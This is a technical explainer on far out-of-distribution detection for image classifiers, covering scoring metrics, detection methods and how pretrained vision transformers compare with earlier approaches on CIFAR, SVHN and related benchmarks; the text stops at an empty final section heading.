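# Have large pretrained vision transformers solved far out-of-distribution detection?

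## What is far-OOD detection, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned to distinguish. Any image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, faces this problem once people use it outside the laboratory. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions and then, in a clinic, receives a photograph of another skin condition or of skin with no lesion. In far-OOD detection, the unfamiliar images differ greatly from the training images, such as house numbers shown to a model trained on animals. Detectors built on large pretrained vision transformers have scored close to perfect on this task since 2021.

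### Why a classifier always answers

A standard classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If the logits for an image x are ℓ_1 to ℓ_K, the probability of class c is

p(c | x) = exp(ℓ_c) / [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K)]

These probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. The formula has no term for "none of these", so a classifier with ten animal classes divides all the probability among them even when the picture shows a house number.

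A classifier usually doesn't divide the probability evenly among its classes when given an out-of-distribution input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point to the exponential function, which grows so fast that modest differences between logits become large differences in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in its top digit was 91%. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and established the practice of using existing image datasets as test outliers.

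Safety researchers wanted a warning signal for such cases. In their research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) place anomaly detection under "monitoring", the work of identifying hazards in deployed systems. They expect that organisations will have to run powerful systems as cautiously as a nuclear power plant or an air traffic control centre, and that anomaly detectors will help because they "can warn human operators of potential hazards". A useful detector has to catch most anomalies and raise few false alarms, since frequent false alarms wear operators out. They also argue that detectors could help against misuse, because people with bad intentions have an incentive to try new methods. A detector could trigger a fail-safe and pass the case to a human.

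The same agenda notes that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous. Noise is about as far from a photograph as an image can get, so even the supposedly easy cases were unsolved in 2021. The motive for this work remains. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts robust behaviour under distribution shift, that is, on data unlike the training data, as part of what makes a model reliable.

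### Near and far outliers

Whether an image is an outlier depends on the task. A photograph of a dog is an outlier for a flower classifier but an ordinary input for a dog-breed classifier. In-distribution (ID) images come from the classes and data source the classifier was trained on. OOD images, or outliers, belong to none of the task's classes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), which brought pretrained vision transformers to this problem, writes this condition as two non-overlapping sets of labels, with classes 1 to K for the task and K+1 to K+O for the outliers.

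Most experiments take one labelled dataset as ID and a second as the source of outliers. A few datasets recur constantly:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of colour pictures only 32 pixels wide, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). CIFAR-100 has a hundred, among them fish, flowers, trees, insects and household devices.
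- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of photographed digits, and MNIST of handwritten ones.
- Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns, while Places365 and LSUN contain scenes.
- ImageNet-1k has a thousand classes of larger photographs, many of them hard to tell apart. TinyImageNet is a reduced version.

When CIFAR-100 is the ID set, SVHN and Textures are standard far-OOD sets and CIFAR-10 is the standard near-OOD set. The two CIFAR datasets share no classes, but some of their classes are very similar. For example, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 counts as an outlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier, even though CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class. The choice of near and far sets varies between papers. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), for instance, uses TinyImageNet as the near set for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, SVHN,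 Textures and Places365 as the far sets.

"Near" and "far" have more than one definition. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call outliers near when their distribution is meaningfully similar to the ID one and far when the two are unrelated. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near outliers differ from the ID images only in what they depict, whereas far outliers also show an obvious change of domain, such as a different style of image. A detector can therefore score well on OpenOOD's far outliers by reacting to either the content or the domain.

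Near outliers are probably the more common problem in practice. Winkens and colleagues contrast a patient with an atypical combination of pathologies, which a medical system will encounter often, with a completely broken sensor, which it will encounter rarely. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual outlier sets for CIFAR because most are far-OOD, while near-OOD inputs are the greater danger to safety-critical systems. The broken sensor still matters because a detector that misses it would be hard to trust with anything subtler.

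Winkens and colleagues admit that the choice of an outlier set is subjective, and they tried to replace the adjectives with a number, the confusion log probability (CLP). They pool the ID and outlier datasets and train five networks to sort the pooled images into all the classes of both. Then they run held-out outliers through the networks and record how much probability lands, wrongly, on ID classes:

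CLP = log [ average over outliers x of the sum over ID classes k of c_k(x) ]

Here c_k(x) is the probability of class k for image x, averaged over the five networks. In natural logarithms, the CLP is about −2.3 if 10% of the probability goes to the ID classes and about −6.9 if 0.1% does, so higher values mean nearer outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, leopards get −1.93 and oak trees −5.34, as expected, since CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but nothing like an oak. Swapping the ID and outlier sets changes the value.

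The CLP did not fix a boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) used a variant of the CLP with three smaller networks and a hand-chosen cut-off of −6.5. Its labels for the two CIFAR pairs were reversed.

| ID set | Outlier set | Winkens and colleagues: CLP range and label | Keshtmand and colleagues: CLP range and label |
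|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6, near | −7.74 to −4.94, near and far |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8, near and far | −4.80 to −3.53, near |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6, far | −7.25 to −6.27, far |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the values are calculated. Winkens and colleagues sum the leaked probability over all ID classes and report the range across outlier classes. Keshtmand and colleagues report a separate value for each ID class, so with a hundred ID classes the same total is divided among a hundred values and each one is lower. Their range for CIFAR-10 against SVHN extends to both sides of their own cut-off, though they treat the pair as far. The line between near and far is therefore a convention, although there is no dispute about extreme cases such as animals against house numbers.

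### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each image an abnormality score and flags the image if the score is above a threshold. The most common measure of a detector's quality, the AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution image.

Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three outliers score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The outlier at 0.9 scores above all three ID images, and the outliers at 0.5 and 0.3 each score above two. Seven of the nine possible outlier-ID pairs are therefore correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of about 78%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and one that puts every outlier above every ID image gets 100%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the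 threshold moves, and the area under it equals the fraction of outlier-ID pairs that are correctly ordered.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that it stays the same whichever group one labels "positive". It also ignores how common outliers are, which can be a drawback. If one in a thousand of a camera's images is an outlier, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary images, the operator gets about fifty false alarms for each real outlier. The AUROC would not reflect that ratio.

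The second common measure, FPR95, does fix a threshold. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers differ on which group counts as positive.

- With ID images as positive, the researcher sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. FPR95 is then the share of outliers that it also accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced the detector ODIN, follows this convention, as do Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*.
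- With outliers as positive, the threshold is set where the detector flags 95% of outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that it flags by mistake. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) has this version.

The two conventions can give quite different results on the same scores. The toy example has too few images for a 95% cutoff, so we use 100%. Accepting all three ID images requires a threshold just above 0.6, which also accepts two of the three outliers, for a false positive rate of 67%. Flagging all three outliers requires a threshold just below 0.3, which also flags one of the three ID images, for a false positive rate of 33%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, as well as some papers that never state which one they follow, which makes their FPR95 values close to useless for comparison.

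Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which also applies to the AUROC. An AUROC of 100% guarantees only that some threshold separates this particular outlier set from the ID images. The gap may be tiny, and a different outlier set may need a different threshold, but whoever deploys the system has to choose one threshold without knowing which outliers it will encounter. They illustrate this with ODIN, which refines the classifier's confidence by rescaling the logits and slightly perturbing the input. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a single threshold that accepted 95% of ID images missed 4% of the TinyImageNet outliers, 11% of the LSUN scenes and 51% of the house numbers. The AUROC for the house numbers was 90%, which many readers would consider good.

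### Four ways to score an image

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** This is the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, and it needs nothing beyond the classifier's ordinary output:

MSP(x) = max over classes c of p(c | x)

A low value suggests an outlier. The absolute level of confidence is a poor guide to correctness, as the 91% for noise shows. But confidence tends to be lower for outliers than for ID images, and detection requires only that difference.

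**Maximum logit.** Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skip the softmax and take the largest logit itself:

MaxLogit(x) = max over classes c of ℓ_c

Their reason is that large datasets contain many similar classes. A photograph of a dog that could be either of two breeds might have logits of 10, 10 and 0. Its MSP is only 0.5, because the two breeds share the probability. An outlier with weak logits of 3, 0 and 0 gets an MSP of 0.91, so MSP wrongly ranks it as more familiar than the dog. The maximum logits, 10 and 3, rank them correctly. For a network trained on ImageNet-1k, Hendrycks and colleagues found that switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the AUROC against Textures from 80% to 87%, but it made almost no difference in a small CIFAR-10 test.

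**Mahalanobis score.** The remaining two methods look at the network's features, the long list of numbers f(x) that the network computes for an image just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the output layer has specialised too narrowly in telling the known classes apart, and that abnormal images stand out better among the features. From the training images they compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The squared distance to the nearest class is

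M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. Consider a single class with two features, mean (0, 0) and a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at ordinary distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point is far more suspicious because it is four standard deviations from the mean in a direction where training images barely vary, while the first is only one standard deviation away in a direction where they vary a lot. Some papers, including the one by Fort and colleagues, put a factor of ½ in front, which doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC.

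**Nearest-neighbour (kNN) score.** The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, dense in the middle and thinning out evenly. Sun and colleagues tested the features of a trained network and found that they did not fit this shape. Their alternative stores the features of all the training images and measures how far a new image lies from its k-th closest one:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_k‖, where z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

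Dividing by the length ‖f(x)‖ puts all feature vectors on a sphere, so only their direction matters. On that sphere, z_k is the k-th closest training image to the test image. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, and set the threshold using only ID images.

No score is best on every outlier set. Sun and colleagues report results for two detectors on the same CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images. The Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 9% of the house-number images, and the kNN detector 28%. On the Places365 scenes, kNN did better, accepting 48% against 84% for Mahalanobis. Papers routinely classify both outlier sets as "far".

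### Vision transformers and their pretraining

All four scores depend on the underlying network, which from 2021 was increasingly a vision transformer (ViT). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to images. A ViT cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. In each layer, self-attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the others. Convolutional networks such as ResNet, the earlier standard, instead build up their representation of an image from small neighbourhoods.

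Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers do very well when they are first trained on a large general dataset, which is called pretraining, and then transferred to a smaller task. Fine-tuning is further training on the ID task, for example on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis and kNN scores can also be computed without fine-tuning, using frozen features, which are the pretrained model's unchanged internal representations of the images. From the ID training set, kNN needs only these features, while Mahalanobis also needs the class labels.

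Pretraining comes in three main kinds. In the oldest, the model learns to predict the label, or category, that people have assigned to each image. The usual dataset is ImageNet-21k, which has roughly 14 million photographs in some 21,000 categories. Fort and colleagues' main models were pretrained on it.

Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels and creates its training task from the images themselves. In the DINO family, a model learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The first DINO models trained on ImageNet without its labels, and later versions used much larger collections. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained on a large pool of images, filtered by automatic curation and mixed with a little ImageNet-1k. Their largest model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they designed it for use with frozen features.

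The third kind learns from images and their accompanying text. The best-known example is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced along with a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains the training step. A batch of N images and their N texts has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. The model has two parts, one for images and one for text, and training pushes their outputs together for the real pairings and apart for the rest. CLIP can then classify images without fine-tuning. A user lists the class names, and the model picks the name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector.

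A house number is OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier because no CIFAR-100 class covers it, and it remains OOD even if the pretraining data contained thousands of house numbers. A network trained only on CIFAR-100 will have seen few or no such outliers in training, but a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the internet may have seen many. This possibility is called pretraining overlap.

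## What did pretrained transformers achieve in 2021, and how hard was far-OOD before them?

In 2021, Fort and colleagues tested whether large-scale pretraining makes a vision transformer better at detecting outliers. They focused mostly on near-OOD detection, which they considered more realistic, and put their far-OOD results in an appendix. They noted that many existing methods already did well on the easier far-OOD benchmarks. Their own far-OOD scores were close to perfect, but several older scores were too.

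### The experiment

The procedure was simple, and apart from the pretrained network it used only standard parts:

1. Fort and colleagues took a public vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The scores below come from a hybrid version, in which a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does.
2. They fine-tuned the whole network on the training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They left out data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) because they got better features without it.
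3. They ran the ID training images through the fine-tuned network and computed the class means and the shared covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis score needs.
4. They scored the ID test images and the outliers with both the Mahalanobis score and MSP, and calculated the AUROC for each.

The detector was given no outliers before the test, although in separate experiments a handful of known outliers raised the scores further. The network correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 91.7% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

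The table's last column gives the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 with outliers as the positive class, so it is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| ID set | Outlier set | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC | ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.58% | 98.77% | 1.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.97% | 99.59% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 98.51% | 97.14% | 4.54% |
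| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.52% | 97.79% | 6.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 97.80% | 97.15% | 8.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 99.03% | 96.28% | 4.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 93.95% | 88.37% | 29.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 96.23% | 92.13% | 18.73% |

The near-perfect scores are for SVHN (house numbers) and Textures. Places365 is harder. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AUROC was even lower for Places365 than for CIFAR-10, which is near-OOD. Fort and colleagues had expected some difficulty, because Places365 is also closer to the CIFAR images than SVHN or Textures are when measured by the confusion log probability of Winkens and colleagues.

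The AUROC values also differ less than the error rates. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AUROC is about four points lower on Places365 than on SVHN, but the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD is more than three times as high.

Fort and colleagues looked at the house-number images that their CIFAR-100 model scored as most in-distribution. Several showed a 2, 5 or 6 in a wiggly typeface, and the most similar training images showed worms. Another had a deep blue background, and the model apparently confused it with a cloud. They think a human could plausibly make the same mistakes. But they show only the few most extreme cases, so the resemblance to worms may not be typical of the rest.

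### The jump in near-OOD detection

The main result was on distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. According to Fort and colleagues, the best earlier AUROC was about 85%, from a model that combined a classifier with an estimate of how probable the features are. The pretrained transformer reached 96%, closing about three quarters of the gap to a perfect score.

The authors took a similar test themselves to see how much room for improvement was left. A program showed 20 images at a time, drawn with equal probability from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the participant clicked on every image that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. Over three sessions and 3,780 images, the average AUROC was 95.9%.

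This is close to the model's 96%, but the two scores come from tasks with the ID and OOD sets swapped. The human test used CIFAR-10 as the ID set because ten classes are easier to remember than a hundred. On that task the model scored 98.5%, so it did better than the researchers who built it.

The scoring favours the model somewhat. A click is a yes-or-no answer, so the human AUROC is the average of two success rates, one on ID images and one on outliers. A model that gives graded scores also gets credit for ranking the doubtful images in the right order. Fort and colleagues don't claim to have measured the best possible human performance, and their sample was only a few people who had built the system. Still, the test suggests that some of these tiny images are hard for anyone to classify, and a few are mislabelled.

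### Far-OOD detection before 2021

Far-OOD detection was still difficult only a few years earlier. One method was to train a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is given the training data, and flag improbable images. It failed because, as Winkens and colleagues recount, generative models trained on images such as CIFAR-10 often rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than images from the ID test set. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) reports that other detectors that worked without class labels were often no better than random guessing.

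Detectors built on ordinary classifiers did better. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020), which Fort and colleagues cite for the state of the art, compares several detectors on convolutional networks trained only on the ID set. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, the AUROC was 79.5% for MSP, 93.9% for ODIN and 98.4% for the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis score is higher than the 97.8% that the pretrained transformer got a year later.

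However, Sastry and Oore followed the usual practice of tuning those two detectors on a random sample of the same outlier dataset used to test them. Someone who deploys a classifier usually can't do this. The detectors performed worse when tuned on artificially manipulated ID images instead.

Their own method needs no outliers at all. It checks whether the activity inside the network fits the class that the network predicts. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, and each channel is a map of where in the image some pattern occurs. For every pair of channels, Sastry and Oore multiply the two maps position by position and add up the products. The sum is large when the two patterns tend to occur in the same places. All these sums together form the layer's Gram matrix:

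G = F Fᵀ

Row i of F contains the activations of channel i at every position. Sastry and Oore also compute versions of G from higher powers of the activations, up to the tenth, so that strong activations count for more.

Next, for each class, they record the smallest and largest value that each entry takes among the training images assigned to that class. A test image gets a penalty for every entry v that falls outside the recorded range:

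- δ(v) = 0 if min ≤ v ≤ max
- δ(v) = (min − v) / |min| if v < min
- δ(v) = (v − max) / |max| if v > max

Suppose one entry ranges from 2 to 10 across the training images that the network classifies as dogs. If the network also classifies a test image as a dog and the entry is 7, there is no penalty. If the entry is 15, the penalty is (15 − 10)/10 = 0.5. The detector adds up the penalties within each layer, divides each total by the layer's average on held-out ID images so that no layer dominates, and sums the results.

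On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, this method scored 96.0% with a ResNet and 97.3% with a DenseNet, another convolutional network. Fort and colleagues cite Sastry and Oore when they write that several approaches get "close to 99%" on this pair, which slightly overstates these scores. Sastry and Oore do report scores around 99% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and for CIFAR-100 against versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet shrunk to 32 pixels.

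AUROC depended heavily on how the outlier images were shrunk. For CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, it was 99.2% when the LSUN scenes were resized and 92.1% when they were cropped. Both sets of scenes come from the same collection, so traces of the resizing probably account for some of the 99.2%.

Two other findings support this. Sastry and Oore could usually detect far outliers much better from the network's early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns, than from its late ones. Their method was also worse than the simplest baseline, MSP, on near outliers, despite being excellent on far ones. With the ResNet, it scored 67.9% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, compared with 77.1% for MSP.

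One far-OOD test, Textures, was not close to solved before pretrained transformers. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019), reports that the Gram detector caught only 68.5% of the textures with a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 images. At the same acceptance rate, it caught all of the Gaussian noise, while MSP caught 18%. The pretrained transformer did much better on Textures, catching 95% of them while flagging 4.27% of ID images. It would have caught at least 95% if it had flagged 5%, as the Gram detector did.

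### Richer features without pretraining

By 2020 researchers were also changing how they trained the network. Winkens and colleagues argue that training a classifier doesn't require it to learn anything beyond what separates its classes. In their example, the data are points in a plane, and the first coordinate is enough to tell the two classes apart. A network trained on this task may discard the second coordinate, which would leave it unable to detect a point whose second coordinate is very unusual.

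Their remedy was contrastive training, in which the network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, for example with a different crop or different colours, and dissimilar features to different images. To do this, it has to represent whatever distinguishes one image from another, even within a class. Sehwag and colleagues combined contrastive training with the Mahalanobis score. In their SSD+ variant, the network also learns to give similar features to images of the same class.

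These methods used only the ID images for training. According to the comparison in *OODformer*, a transformer paper from 2021, SSD+ reached 98.2% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 78.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Richer features from the ID images had thus nearly solved the detection of SVHN's house numbers, while the detection of near outliers had hardly changed.

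### A second transformer with the same result

*OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) gives an independent check on the results of Fort and colleagues. Koner and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR and applied the Mahalanobis score to its features. Their version of the score uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. They attribute the method's success to self-attention.

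The table gives AUROC values for the older methods and the two transformers. The values for contrastive training and SSD+ come from Koner and colleagues, and those in the first three rows come from Sastry and Oore, who used a ResNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN (far) | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (near) | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 79.5% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
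| Mahalanobis, tuned on outliers | 99.1% | 98.4% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| Gram matrices | 99.5% | 96.0% | 79.0% | 67.9% |
| Contrastive training (Winkens and colleagues) | 99.5% | 95.6% | 92.9% | 78.3% |
| SSD+ (Sehwag and colleagues) | 99.9% | 98.2% | 93.4% | 78.3% |
| Pretrained transformer (Fort and colleagues) | 99.6% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| OODformer (Koner and colleagues) | 99.5% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 96.1% |

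The two transformer papers' results agree to within about half a point on every pair. Koner and colleagues claim a new state of the art on all datasets, but their table shows SSD+ slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, their model beats SSD+ by 0.1 points. The large gains are on the two near-OOD pairs. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Koner and colleagues report a gain of 17.8 points, and Fort and colleagues report 11. The gains differ mainly because Koner and colleagues leave out the hybrid model, which scored 85%.

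On some far outliers, pretrained transformers did worse than the older methods. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, OODformer scored 94.6% against LSUN and 92.5% against resized ImageNet images. The Gram detector scored about 99% on both, though the two papers may have used different copies of the images. If the older scores did depend on traces of resizing, a detector that relies more on image content could well score lower and still be better.

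Most of the progress in 2021 was in near-OOD detection. There was almost no room to improve on house numbers, the most common far-OOD test, but there was more on Textures and Places365. On Places365, Fort and colleagues improved on Winkens and colleagues from 82% to 94% with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, and from 95% to 98.5% with CIFAR-10. Near-OOD detection has stayed difficult for older types of detectors. In a comparison in *RankOOD* (2025), MSP still scores 80.3% on near outliers for CIFAR-100.

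### What a near-perfect score leaves over

An AUROC of 97.8% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN sounds like a solved problem. Whether it would be one in practice depends on how rare outliers are. If a fraction π of all images are outliers, and the detector catches a share t of them while flagging a share f of the ID images, the share of its alarms that are real, known as its precision, is

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

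For this pair, t is 95% and f is 8.42%. Suppose a system processes a million images, of which 1,000 are outliers. The detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 8.42% of the 999,000 ordinary images, or about 84,000 false alarms. Only about 1.1% of the alarms are real, so an operator would have to look at about 90 flagged images, on average, to find one outlier.

This doesn't show up in the benchmark because outliers are common there. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images and the CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000. The same detector at the same threshold would flag about 24,700 house numbers and 842 ordinary images, a precision of 97%. Fort and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does take precision into account, and it is 98.9% for this pair. That figure also depends on the share of outliers in the test, which is almost three quarters.

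The rate of one outlier in a thousand images is an assumption. If it were one in ten, more than half of the alarms would be real. An operator could also choose a stricter threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more outliers. The 84,000 false alarms may be tolerable if each one is easy to handle, for example by passing the image to a second model, but hardly so if each one stops a machine or needs a doctor's attention.

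If one image in a thousand is an outlier and a detector catches 95% of outliers, it can flag no more than about 0.1% of ordinary images for at least half of its alarms to be real. Of the eight dataset pairs that Fort and colleagues tested, only CIFAR-10 against Textures meets that standard, with 0.05% of ordinary images flagged. That figure is uncertain because it corresponds to only five of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

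## Does the result hold for newer models and for tasks with many classes?

The 2021 results came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21k and from ID tasks with ten or a hundred classes. Researchers have since tested larger models with more pretraining data, often with ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand classes, as the ID task. On CIFAR-10, far-OOD detection has stayed close to perfect, even without fine-tuning. On ImageNet-1k, the best detectors still miss about one far outlier in ten on average, and considerably more on some outlier sets.

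### Near and far outliers on small images

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested three sizes of DINOv3 with frozen features and no class labels. Without labels there are no class means, so their version of the Mahalanobis score treats all the ID training images as one cloud, with a single mean μ and a single covariance matrix Σ:

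M(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

They also built a second detector, ReSCOPED, which works quite differently. It trains a small diffusion model on the ID features. From this the detector gets the gradient s(z) of the log-probability, which points from a feature vector z towards more probable ones, and the curvature κ(z), which measures how quickly that gradient changes around z. The score compares the two:

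T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

Suppose the features formed a standard Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The gradient would be −z and the curvature would be d, so T would equal ‖z‖²/d. When d is large, nearly all points in the cloud have a squared length close to d, so their T is close to 1. T is about 4 for a point twice as far from the centre and 0 at the centre itself, even though the centre is the most probable point. ReSCOPED flags both points because their T values are rare among ID images. This is meant to avoid the earlier failure in which generative models assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to ID images.

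The table gives AUROC values with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. Barkley and colleagues shrank all images to 32 pixels and then enlarged them, so that outliers could not be identified by differences in resolution.

| DINOv3 size | SVHN (far), Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 (near), Mahalanobis | SVHN (far), ReSCOPED | CIFAR-100 (near), ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.7% | 86.4% | 99.4% | 86.4% |
| Base | 99.0% | 92.3% | 96.8% | 91.9% |
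| Large | 98.3% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

With the small model, the Mahalanobis detector scores 13 points higher on far outliers than on near ones. With the large model the gap is about one point, and for ReSCOPED it disappears. The gap narrows mostly because the near score rises, but the far score also falls. The Mahalanobis detector puts 0.3% of the pairs of far outliers and ID images in the wrong order with the small model and 1.7% with the large one.

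A larger model is therefore not necessarily better at rejecting house numbers. The reason is unclear. Barkley and colleagues plotted the scores for the near outliers and found that, as the model grows, the ID scores spread out but the outliers move away even faster. Perhaps the house numbers don't move away fast enough to offset the wider spread. The problem doesn't affect all far outliers, since models of all three sizes detected photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset with an AUROC of 100%.

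The large frozen model still scores slightly below the fine-tuned transformer of Fort and colleagues, which reached 99.6% on SVHN and 98.5% on CIFAR-100. But detection now requires less than it did in 2021, since the frozen model comes within two points of those scores with unlabelled ID images and no adaptation to CIFAR-10.

### From ten classes to a hundred

A later experiment on DINOv3 seems at first to show that house numbers are harder to detect than near outliers. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, trained classification layers on frozen features from DINOv3-Huge and used MSP as the detection score. They compared three kinds of layer:

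- an ordinary layer with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number to make the confidence more realistic;
- VBLL, an existing Bayesian layer, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each;
- IBProbit, their own Bayesian layer.

IBProbit divides the class scores by a number that differs from image to image:

s(x) = √(1 + q‖x‖² + xᵀΣx)

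Here x is the image's feature vector with a constant appended, Σ is the remaining uncertainty about the weights, and q is a small constant that keeps this uncertainty from vanishing as training goes on. Σ is small in directions along which the training features were large and frequent, because the data constrain the weights there. An image whose features point in an unfamiliar direction gets a large s(x), which shrinks its class scores towards zero and lowers the model's confidence.

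The table gives their FPR95 values. ID images are presumably the positive class, so each value is the share of outliers the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID images.

| ID set | Outlier set | Ordinary layer | VBLL | IBProbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

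CIFAR-100 against SVHN is by far the hardest pair for every layer, but the near pair in the table has a different ID set, CIFAR-10. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set for both, SVHN images are at least as easy to detect as the near outliers. The fair comparison for the last row would be CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Marković and colleagues did not test.

The table does show the effect of the ID task. The first and last rows use the same features, outliers and scoring method, but the error rate is 9 to 22 times as high with CIFAR-100. Part of the increase probably comes from MSP, which works less well when a task has many similar classes. But MSP can't explain all of it, because the Mahalanobis detector of Fort and colleagues also wrongly flagged more than four times as many ID images on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

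### A thousand classes

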